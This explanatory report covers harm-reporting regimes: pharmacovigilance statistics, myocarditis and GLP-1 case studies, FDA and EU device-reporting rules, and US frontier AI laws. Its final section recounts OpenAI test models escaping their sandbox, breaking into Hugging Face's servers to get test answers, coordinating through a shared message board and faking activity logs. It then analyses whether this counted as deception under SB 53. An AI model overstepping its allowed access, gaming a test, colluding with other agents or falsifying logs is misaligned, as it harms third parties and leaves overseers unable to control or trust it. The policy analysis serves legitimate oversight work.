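Reporting rates vary widely, even among severe reactions, so it would be a mistake to multiply every count by 17. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin come away. Doctors reported only 4% of 674 cases over six years, or one in 25. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had their reactions reported. In a group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, 47.5% did.

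Underreporting doesn't affect the PRR if it is the same for every harm and every drug. When it varies, as it does here, it can create a false signal or hide a real one. Underreporting also makes trends hard to interpret. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Greater use of drugs therefore can't explain the whole increase, but the figures don't show whether drugs caused more harm per prescription or doctors reported a larger share of the harm.

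### Observed against expected cases

If analysts know how many people took a drug, they can estimate how many would have suffered the harm by coincidence:

**expected cases = people × length of window in years × background rate**

Suppose 10 million people take a new drug, and the regulator counts cases of a rare illness that start within 30 days of the first dose. The background rate is 2 per 100,000 person-years. Following them for 30 days gives about 820,000 person-years, so about 16 people would develop the illness even if the drug were harmless. Random variation would usually put the number between 9 and 25. If hospitals recorded 60 cases, the excess would be about 44, or 4.4 per million people.

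The length of the window matters as much here as in crash reporting. With a seven-day window, the expected number of coincidental cases falls to about four. The shorter window makes the excess much clearer if the drug causes harm within days, but misses harm that takes three weeks to develop. The formula gives this number for any window, but nobody has published the calculation for NHTSA's 30 seconds.

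Because of underreporting, a count below the expected number proves very little. If doctors report 6% of cases, ten reports represent about 167 real ones, far more than the 16 expected. A count well above the expected number is strong evidence of an excess, since underreporting lowers the count. Publicity can weaken that evidence, though, because doctors who are looking for a condition find mild cases that the background rate never included.

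### Where exposure figures come from

Sales are the easiest source of exposure data. If a company sells 73 million daily doses and everyone takes one a day, patients have used the drug for 200,000 patient-years. Sales overstate use when pharmacies don't sell their stock or patients don't finish the bottle. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) used sales to measure underreporting for two eye medicines, comparing spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses used in a study that actively monitored patients.

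Companies in the EU also submit periodic safety reports covering worldwide experience with a drug. These include estimates of exposure, often in patient-years calculated from sales. A total in patient-years doesn't show how long each person took the drug. For example, 100,000 patient-years could mean 100,000 people treated for a year or 1.2 million treated for a month. A reaction that occurs only in the first week would have 12 times as many chances to occur in the larger group.

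Linked health records are better because they show who received a drug, when, and what happened to them afterwards. They also include people who didn't take it, so analysts can measure the background rate in the same data. A hospital diagnosis enters the records whether or not the doctor suspects the drug, which avoids the biases of spontaneous reporting. In effect, researchers apply a presence rule to everyone and then calculate how many cases were coincidences. The main weakness is that prescription records can't confirm that patients took the drugs they collected. Vaccines avoid this problem because clinics record each injection.

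### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

In 2021, reports began to link the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared reported cases of myocarditis and pericarditis, an inflammation of the heart's lining, with the number they expected from published background rates. Science News' *The benefits of COVID-19 mRNA vaccines outweigh the risk* gives their figures for second doses. These are some of the results for girls and women:

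| Age | Second doses | Expected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–17 | 2.2 million | 0–2 | 19 |
| 18–24 | 5.2 million | 1–6 | 23 |
| 30–39 | 9.4 million | 2–18 | 11 |
| 50–64 | 18.7 million | 4–36 | 18 |

Girls aged 12 to 17 and women aged 50 to 64 had almost the same number of cases. But the older group had received more than eight times as many doses and was expected to have more cases, so only the girls' count was alarming. The excess was even clearer among boys and young men.

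The observed and expected numbers have to cover the same kinds of cases. *Myocarditis or Pericarditis Events After BNT162b2 Vaccination*, a study of adolescents in Ontario, took its expected numbers from emergency department visits and hospital admissions between 2015 and 2019. The researchers repeated their analysis without two vaccinated patients who had neither visited an emergency department nor been admitted to hospital, because the earlier records would have missed similar cases.

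A much larger study then measured the risk without relying on people to report suspected side effects. Karlstad, Hovi and colleagues (2022), in *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study*, linked vaccination and hospital records for 23.1 million people aged 12 and over in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. They excluded anyone with recent heart inflammation and compared the risk in the 28 days after each dose with the risk during unvaccinated time. They adjusted for age, sex, existing illnesses and other differences, and stopped following people who tested positive for COVID-19 so that the infection's effects on the heart wouldn't be attributed to the vaccine.

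The results for men aged 16 to 24 were:

| | Cases | Person-years | Cases per 100,000 person-years | Adjusted rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | 149 | 794,600 | 18.8 | 1 |
| After two Pfizer doses | 37 | 41,500 | 89.1 | 5.3 (3.7–7.7) |
| After two Moderna doses | 15 | 5,800 | 258.4 | 13.8 (8.1–23.7) |

These rates are per year, but the period of extra risk is short. A rate ratio of 13.8 implies that about 93% of the cases after a second Moderna dose were due to the vaccine. Multiplying 258.4 by 93% and by 28/365 gives about 18 extra cases per 100,000 young men, and the same calculation for Pfizer gives five to six. For men aged 40 and over, the ratio after two Pfizer doses was 1.08, with an interval that included 1 (no effect).

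The adjusted case rate was higher after Moderna, although the raw count was higher after Pfizer. Across all ages and both sexes, the study found 115 cases after a second Pfizer dose and 60 after a second Moderna dose, but the Nordic countries had vaccinated about six times as many people with Pfizer. The adjusted rate ratios were 1.75 for Pfizer and 6.57 for Moderna.

An average over the whole population can be just as misleading. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* estimated 0.38 cases per 100,000 vaccinated people. The Nordic figure for extra cases in young men after two Moderna doses was nearly 50 times higher. Some of that gap comes from different methods, but a population average also includes many people at little risk, who make up most of the total. AI incident rates could hide similar variation if a regulator combined an agent's work on email with its work on medical orders.

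Regulators used the breakdowns. Talbot, Lee and colleagues report that in June 2021 a US advisory committee concluded that the vaccines' benefits clearly outweighed the risk, and kept recommending them for all eligible ages. In British Columbia, linked health records showed more myocarditis with Moderna than with Pfizer, especially in younger males. *Cohort profile* reports that these analyses supported a decision to prefer Pfizer for younger people.

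In June 2025, the FDA (2025) required the warning on US labels to include rates estimated from insurance claims. The estimates for the week after vaccination with the 2023–2024 vaccines were about 8 cases per million doses overall and 27 per million in males aged 12 to 24. These figures are unadjusted, so they include cases that would have occurred without the vaccine. At the Nordic background rate, about four cases per million young men would occur in any week. The comparable US number is probably higher, because the US figures also include pericarditis and patients who weren't admitted to hospital.

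### Suicidal thoughts and GLP-1 drugs

Exposure data led to the opposite conclusion for GLP-1 drugs, a class that includes semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, and liraglutide. *Association of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists with suicidal ideation and self-injury* (Hurtado, Robles and colleagues, 2024) traces the concern to Icelandic reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury in July 2023. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened a review of about 150 reports that month. A 2023 Reuters search of the FDA's database, described in KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*, found 265 reports since 2010.

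These numbers were small compared with the number of people taking the drugs. Schoretsanitis and colleagues say that more than 20 million people a year take liraglutide or semaglutide. Suppose they take the drug for an average of six months that year and have the same suicide rate as users of another diabetes drug in Scandinavia, 0.18 per 1,000 person-years. About 1,800 of them would die by suicide while taking the drug even if it had no effect, and many more would have suicidal thoughts. A few hundred reports over several years can't show whether the real number is higher.

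The disproportionality analysis by Schoretsanitis and colleagues found a weak signal for suicidal thoughts with semaglutide. Among 36 million reports to the World Health Organization's database, 94 concerned suicidal thoughts with the drug, compared with about 65 expected. The ROR of 1.45 (interval 1.18 to 1.77) met the study's criteria for a signal but would have failed a test requiring a PRR of at least 2. Liraglutide had an ROR of 1.04 and no signal.

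Depression was a plausible alternative explanation. Semaglutide's ROR was 4.45 among reports that also mentioned an antidepressant and 1.28 among the rest, where the information component no longer met the threshold. Semaglutide might be riskier for people with depression, or doctors and patients might be quicker to report suicidal thoughts in someone already being treated for depression. The researchers reasonably called for urgent clarification, but more reports of the same kind couldn't have provided it.

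Ueda, Söderling and colleagues used national prescription and death records from Sweden and Denmark in *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death* (2024). They followed 124,517 people who started a GLP-1 drug between 2013 and 2021 and 174,036 who started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug that doctors prescribe in similar situations. Because both groups needed treatment, comparing them removes some of the differences between people with diabetes and everyone else. They also weighted the comparison group to match the GLP-1 users on age, psychiatric history and many other characteristics.

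There were 77 suicides among GLP-1 users and 71 in the comparison group. The proportion who died by suicide was about 50% higher among GLP-1 users, but they were also followed for longer, an average of 2.7 years compared with 2.3. The weighted rates were 0.23 and 0.18 per 1,000 person-years, with a hazard ratio of 1.25 (0.83 to 1.88). That result is compatible with no effect, but also with up to 16 additional suicides per 100,000 person-years, which would mean many deaths among millions of users. Combining suicide with non-fatal self-harm gave more events and a more reassuring hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.97).

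The main analysis counted people as GLP-1 users for up to five years, even if they stopped taking the drug. Such a long involvement window could dilute a real effect. Another analysis stopped counting people once they switched drugs or went more than about 90 days past their last supply. The hazard ratio barely changed, at 1.27, but the number of deaths fell by almost half and the interval widened to between 0.76 and 2.15.

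Later studies also found no increase in risk, although their results depended on the comparison. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicide or suicide attempts* found a hazard ratio of 0.93 against SGLT2 inhibitors and 0.58 against DPP-4 inhibitors, another class of diabetes drugs. The second result may reflect a protective effect, or doctors may give DPP-4 inhibitors to patients who are already at higher risk. *Association of GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists With Risk of Suicidal Ideation and Behaviour* pooled four studies, but their results differed so much that its interval ran from a 92% reduction to a fourfold increase.

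In April 2024, the EMA's safety committee concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal behaviour, and it left the labels unchanged. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024) cites two studies of electronic health records among its reasons. The UK regulator agreed in September 2024, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal behaviour* (2024). In January 2024, the FDA had also found no link, but it couldn't rule out a small risk because individual trials had recorded so few cases, according to WTOP's *Popular weight-loss drugs shouldn’t carry suicide warnings, FDA says* (2026).

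The FDA (2026) then combined 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also used insurance claims to compare intentional self-harm among 1.16 million new GLP-1 users and 1.08 million new users of SGLT2 inhibitors, all with type 2 diabetes, and again found no increase. In January 2026 it asked the manufacturers to remove the suicide warnings from Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound. The labels had carried those warnings since the drugs were approved, because of experience with older weight-loss medicines.

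The two analyses compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. Randomisation makes the trial groups comparable, but trials usually exclude people with suicidal thoughts, who might be the most vulnerable. Insurance records include such people, but capture self-harm only when it leads to a medical claim. Together, the analyses indicate that a large increase in risk is very unlikely for typical patients, but they are less informative about people with serious psychiatric illness. In the Scandinavian study, the hazard ratio for people with a psychiatric history was also 1.25, with an interval from 0.77 to 2.02.

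Australia's regulator, the TGA, interpreted similar evidence differently. In December 2025, six weeks before the FDA's decision, it aligned the warnings about suicidal thoughts across all GLP-1 drugs. Australian Pharmacist (2025) explains that the TGA's expert committee had found too little evidence of an association but wanted the labels to be consistent. The new text says that people have reported suicidal behaviour and thoughts with these drugs, which would be true of almost any drug with millions of users. It also tells health professionals to monitor patients for depression, suicidal thoughts and changes in mood, and to weigh the benefits and risks for anyone who has suicidal thoughts or has attempted suicide.

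The FDA has since added a different warning to the same drugs. In November, its *MedWatch Alert* (2026) required all GLP-1 labels to mention a potential increased risk of NAION, a rare condition that can cause permanent vision loss in one eye.

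## Medical devices: reports that omit the AI, and a duty triggered by a rate

Medicine is the one field where companies have long had a general duty to report harms from AI products. The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled devices, two systems that screened for cervical cancer, in 1995, according to Reuters' 2026 special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Also in 1995, the agency published its main reporting rule for medical devices, when most of them were hardware. That rule applies to every device on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which now has at least 1,357 entries.

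### "Caused or contributed"

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a manufacturer to report within 30 days of receiving information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies if the information reasonably suggests that the device malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. This second requirement is a binding duty to report near misses, which Schwab and colleagues found in none of the AI reporting provisions they surveyed.

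Hospitals must also report device-linked deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. This helps when the manufacturer can't see what happened to the patient.

Under 21 CFR 803.3, as reproduced by LegalFix, a device "caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury if it "was or may have been a factor", including through failure, malfunction, poor design, manufacture, labelling or user error. This contribution rule has a low threshold. As with unprompted drug reports, suspicion is enough, and a report is not an admission.

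Including user error matters for AI because a person usually acts on the output, as the pharmacist did in the insulin example. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. Among the recalled devices, the most common type of reported problem was in how people used them (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong output (10). A rule that excluded user error would have missed many of these problems.

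### What the FDA's database leaves out

The FDA puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE, which receives several hundred thousand a year. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields, which include the device's brand and model, the type of event, codes for what went wrong, who was operating the device and which other medical products the patient was using. No field records whether the device contains AI, whether an AI feature was on or how often people use the device. The problem codes don't separate AI from conventional software either. Ren and colleagues explain that the two share one top-level category. A report's narrative may mention the AI, but only if its writer thought the AI was relevant.

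Researchers therefore match MAUDE reports to the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices. The FDA compiled this list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and doesn't consider it complete. Matching finds reports about products that contain AI, whether or not the AI played a part in the harm. A report of a cracked screen on an ultasound scanner would count if the scanner also had an AI feature. This is in effect a presence rule even looser than the one for car crashes, because the AI needn't have been running.

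Reuters found 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the list. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. This isn't a reliable count of AI failures, because some of the 115 may concern ordinary software, and some of the other reports may describe an AI error that the reporter saw only as a wrong reading.

Even a clear complaint about the AI can be hard to classify. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors, which use AI to interpret heart rhythms, had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the way data were displayed or to confused users, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. An outsider can't tell from the public reports how many of the 16 alleged misses were real.

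The FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate rates, follow them over time or compare devices, citing underreporting, inaccurate reports, unverified causes and the lack of data on device use. In 2026 the FDA announced that AEMS, a combined system for drugs, vaccines, devices and food, would replace MAUDE in May. Combining the reports doesn't by itself provide the data on device use needed to calculate rates.

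### 943 reports, mostly about two products

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of these reports. It links 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

| Product | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory system that identifies microbes | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
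| Dario blood glucose monitor | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| All others | 310 | 39 | 0 | 349 |
| Total | 857 | 84 | 2 | 943 |

Two products account for 63% of the reports. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but in its own table the four largest product categories account for only 82%.

Babic and colleagues caution that the two products aren't necessarily worse than the rest. People may use them more, or their manufacturers may report more diligently. Having few reports doesn't show that a device is safe, either. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both involved a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Ren and colleagues found that 826 of their 903 devices had no reports in MAUDE and no safety notices in the 18 European countries they searched. Some of those devices may be very safe or little used, but others may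 make mistakes that nobody traces to them. For example, a doctor who finds a tumour a year late may never learn that software missed it on an earlier scan.

Neither of the two deaths appears to involve the device. One patient's family later clarified that the death was unrelated to the glucose monitor. The other patient had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the monitor had contributed. Under the FDA's instructions, a report should count as a death only if the reporter believes the device was or may have been a factor.

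Babic and colleagues also object to a report about HeartFlow, a system that analyses heart scans. A patient received a negative result, later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow traced the false result to an analyst's mistake, not to its software, so the researchers consider "injury" the wrong label. The label seems defensible, because the regulation covers injuries in which the device was a factor through human error, and the false result may have delayed treatment. The report has no standard field showing whether the software, the analyst or both went wrong.

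Many reports also lack basic facts. Among reports on AI-enabled devices, 32% omitted the date of the event and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation, compared with 22% and 13% of reports on devices in general. Without a date, an investigator may not be able to tell which software version was in use.

### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

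Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly occurred after TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries.

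Reports rose ninefold, from about 2.7 a year before the AI to 25 a year after it. To find out whether the risk per operation also rose, an analyst would first need the number of operations, which Reuters doesn't give. The following example uses the real report counts, but the number of operations and the share of problems reported are invented.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 8 | 100 |
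| Operations (invented) | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 operations | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of problems reported (invented) | 20% | 40% |
| Problems per 1,000 operations | 6.7 | 6.3 |

With these figures, the risk hardly changed. If surgeons had instead used TruDi equally often and reported the same share of problems in both periods, the risk would have risen ninefold.

Reporting habits could well have changed. Publicity about AI and the lawsuits may have made surgeons and hospitals quicker to blame the device. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a recall that began in September 2023, and a recall can prompt people to report earlier problems. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent in 2024, and a new owner may handle complaints differently. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

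The injuries are less likely to go unreported, but there are too few of them to show whether the risk rose. There was one injury in the three years before the change and ten in the four years after it, so the yearly rate was 7.5 times as high, with a 95% interval from about 1.07 to more than 300. If yearly use of TruDi was even 10% higher after the change, the injury counts alone would be compatible with no increase in risk. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, so an analyst would also want to know how many operations he performed and how difficult they were.

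Hospitals may not all have installed the AI software at once, so some of the later reports could concern the old version. Even with the new version, a surgeon might not have used the AI features. TruDi was a navigation system before it had AI, and an error in locating an instrument could come from its tracking equipment or from a poor match between the scan and the patient's head. The most informative comparison would be between hospitals with and without the AI software in the same months, since publicity would affect both groups. This comparison requires the software version in every report and a count of operations for each version.

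Integra told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the lawsuits' allegations and has told the courts that it distributed TruDi but didn't design or manufacture it.

Integra's description would fit reports made under a presence rule. Under the US rule, a company must report an injury only if it has information reasonably suggesting that the device may have contributed, so a mandatory report should indicate more than the device's presence. But Integra is right that the reports don't establish a cause, and the FDA agrees. The rise is still a signal, and Integra is best placed to supply the missing numbers.

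The United States may eventually get better data on performance. FDA (2026) asked in August for views on how to monitor generative AI devices once they are on the market. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit, is looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use.

### A rise in the rate as the trigger

Some AI faults show up only across many cases. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical device that estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease. If one patient doesn't have the disease, the estimate may still be right, because it allows a 20% chance of that. If only 30 of the 100 have the disease, the device is clearly wrong, but no individual patient's case would prompt a report.

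Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which governs medical devices, has a trigger better suited to such patterns. Manufacturers report serious incidents individually under a separate article. Under Article 88, they must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of lesser incidents or expected side effects. This duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks.

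MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), draft guidance from a group representing national regulators, gives examples of trends a manufacturer might report, such as an adhesive patch causing more rashes than expected or mild eye irritations turning into scratched corneas. The equivalent legal article for laboratory tests also covers an increase in wrong results, such as false positives, compared with the manufacturer's stated performance. A similar duty would suit AI products whose developers publish error rates.

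The trigger is a rate, so it needs a denominator. GHTF's *Global Guidance for Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* (2006), from an international task force on device regulation, divides the number of events in a period by the amount of use in that period. It argues that manufacturers must do this because only they have the market data. The European Commission's draft form, the *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, lets them choose among several denominators, including units distributed, tests performed, episodes of use and devices currently installed. The choice matters for software because if hospitals double the number of scans they run on the same installed program, incidents per installation will probably double while incidents per scan stay the same.

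### How the trigger works, with numbers

Suppose an AI tool highlights fractures on X-rays. It occasionally misses a minor one, and the patient has to come back the next day but suffers no serious harm. The manufacturer's documentation predicts two such incidents per 10,000 scans. Hospitals run 20,000 scans a month, so the expected number is four a month.

If incidents are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is:

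**P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!**

With λ = 4, the chances of zero to eight incidents add up to 97.9%, so nine or more would occur by chance in 2.1% of months, and eight or more in 5.1%. A manufacturer that treats anything below 5% as statistically significant would therefore investigate at nine incidents. If hospitals had run 40,000 scans that month, the expected number would be eight, and nine incidents would not be unusual.

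The manufacturer writes the baseline, however. Article 88 compares incidents with the "foreseeable" frequency in the manufacturer's own technical documentation, and lets the manufacturer choose the statistical method and the observation period. Suppose the tool's real rate is four incidents per 10,000 scans. The chance of noticing depends on what the documentation predicted:

| Predicted incidents per 10,000 scans | Expected per month | Count that triggers | Chance of reaching it in a month |
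|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 41% |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 18% |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 3% |

Patients experience the same number of incidents in all three rows. A manufacturer that predicted many incidents will rarely have to report, while one that predicted few, or has a good past record, will reach its trigger sooner. The duty depends on a change from the baseline, not on how high the rate is, so a product that has always performed badly may never trigger it. For the same reason, the number of trend reports can't show which of two products is safer.

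A longer observation period makes a doubled rate easier to detect, but the manufacturer has to wait longer for the result. If the manufacturer in the first row counts incidents over three months, it expects 12 and investigates at 19. This gives it an 87% chance of detecting the doubled rate at the end of the quarter. Testing every month is faster, but even if the rate never changes, the manufacturer has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm a year. GHTF's guidance bases reporting on a sustained increase, which reduces false alarms, but also recommends reporting a sudden large jump immediately.

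Products with very heavy use have the opposite problem: at 20 million scans a month, with 4,000 incidents expected, a rise of less than 3% can be statistically significant. An increase must also affect the balance of benefits and risks to be reportable, which excludes such trivial changes, but the manufacturer makes that judgment as well.

Uneven detection can hide a real increase in incidents. Under the MDCG draft, manufacturers are to consider events worldwide, whereas GHTF's guidance would include only markets with established incident reporting. If the fracture tool's manufacturer adds 20,000 scans from countries where nobody reports incidents, the expected number rises from four to eight, and nine incidents no longer stand out.

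Regulators can assess a trend report themselves and order the manufacturer to act, and the Commission's draft form covers any changes to the thresholds that result from the investigation. These checks are of little use if the baseline is so high that the manufacturer never has to file a first report. The details may change under a proposal to simplify the device rules and reduce their burden (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

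A new product may have no history from which to calculate a baseline. GHTF's guidance suggests using risk analysis, published research or data on competitors' equivalent devices. If these don't provide a credible figure, the manufacturer should report every incident individually.

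## The Hugging Face breach and the US frontier AI rules

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for the most capable AI models, and these laws mostly require a report only after a death or an injury. Medical device makers, by contrast, must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it could seriously hurt somebody next time. The states' shared definition of a reportable incident had its first prominent test in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the breach.

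### The breach in order

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI agent had run the attack from start to finish. It said it had stopped the intrusion, found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public, and informed law enforcement.

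On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent ran on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, so it had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. It had confined them to an isolated test environment. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

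OpenAI said on 28 July that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. In late August two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left notes for one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

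*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports these findings and describes the investigation's limits. OpenAI gave the investigators access to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

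### Only the developer could say whose agent it was

Hugging Face could tell that an agent had attacked it, but not which model the agent used. It thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Its logs showed what the agent did on its servers, but OpenAI had the records of the test that had sent the agent there. The public learned whose models were responsible because OpenAI made the connection and announced it. According to KQED, Hugging Face had shut the intrusion down days before the announcement.

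If OpenAI had never made the connection, or had not disclosed it, the breach would probably have been counted as an ordinary cyberattack by an unknown criminal. California lets members of the public report AI incidents, but the reporting form must include the reasons the incident qualifies. On 16 July, Hugging Face couldn't have said whether the law covered the model.

An open-weight model would have made this even harder, since its developer usually has no record of how others use it. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend across the whole supply chain. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents to whoever runs them.

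Even after the announcement, outsiders depended on OpenAI for the details. Two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later published a technical report, and it also notified the EU's AI Office. But a company under less scrutiny could have stopped at a short announcement.

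### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will apply from 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the California law, has the full definition. An incident qualifies if it fits any one of four clauses:

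| Clause | What must have happened | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Somebody accessed, changed or took a frontier model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or bodily injury | No injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialised and caused harm | Far too little harm |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model caused death or bodily injury | Control arguably lost, but no injury |
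| Deception | A frontier model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in circumstances that meet two further conditions | Disputed |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies them has the model.

The catastrophe clause depends on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The breach closely matches the descriptions of an unsupervised cyberattack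 and of evading control, but the harm was far below both thresholds.

This is a contribution rule, because the model has to be a material cause of the harm. Nobody disputes that the models caused the harm in the Hugging Face case, so the breach is excluded because of the amount and type of harm. A loss of control that breaks one person's wrist is reportable, but one that destroys $900 million of business records and injures nobody isn't, unless the deception clause applies. China's cybersecurity rules treat direct losses of about $700,000 as serious enough to report, a threshold about 1,400 times lower.

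### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm. It is in effect a duty to report one narrow kind of near miss, and an incident must meet all three of the clause's elements.

The test requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena applied it in July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had just used every available means to solve the task. Evidence published in August makes deception much harder to deny, since faking an activity log is a direct way to mislead whoever monitors it.

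The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED treats the breach as excluded because it happened during a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, developers wouldn't have to report deception during testing, when they run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

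Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy, because a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than 50 deaths. The opposite view is also reasonable, because the models carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control, two of the three routes to catastrophe that the law names.

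The law also doesn't specify the baseline for judging whether risk has increased. If OpenAI already believed that its models could do this, the breach confirmed a known risk rather than revealing a higher one. A developer that had already assumed a high risk could therefore argue that it had less to report, much as a device maker that predicts many incidents rarely has to file a trend report.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the legislature hadn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke about two weeks before the investigators published their finding about the faked logs, which bears on the one clause in doubt. But on 30 November,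 Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met the states' definition.

The officials' conclusion is defensible, but the opposite conclusion also became defensible once the August evidence came out. Two companies with the same breach could therefore file differently, and both would have a reasonable legal argument.

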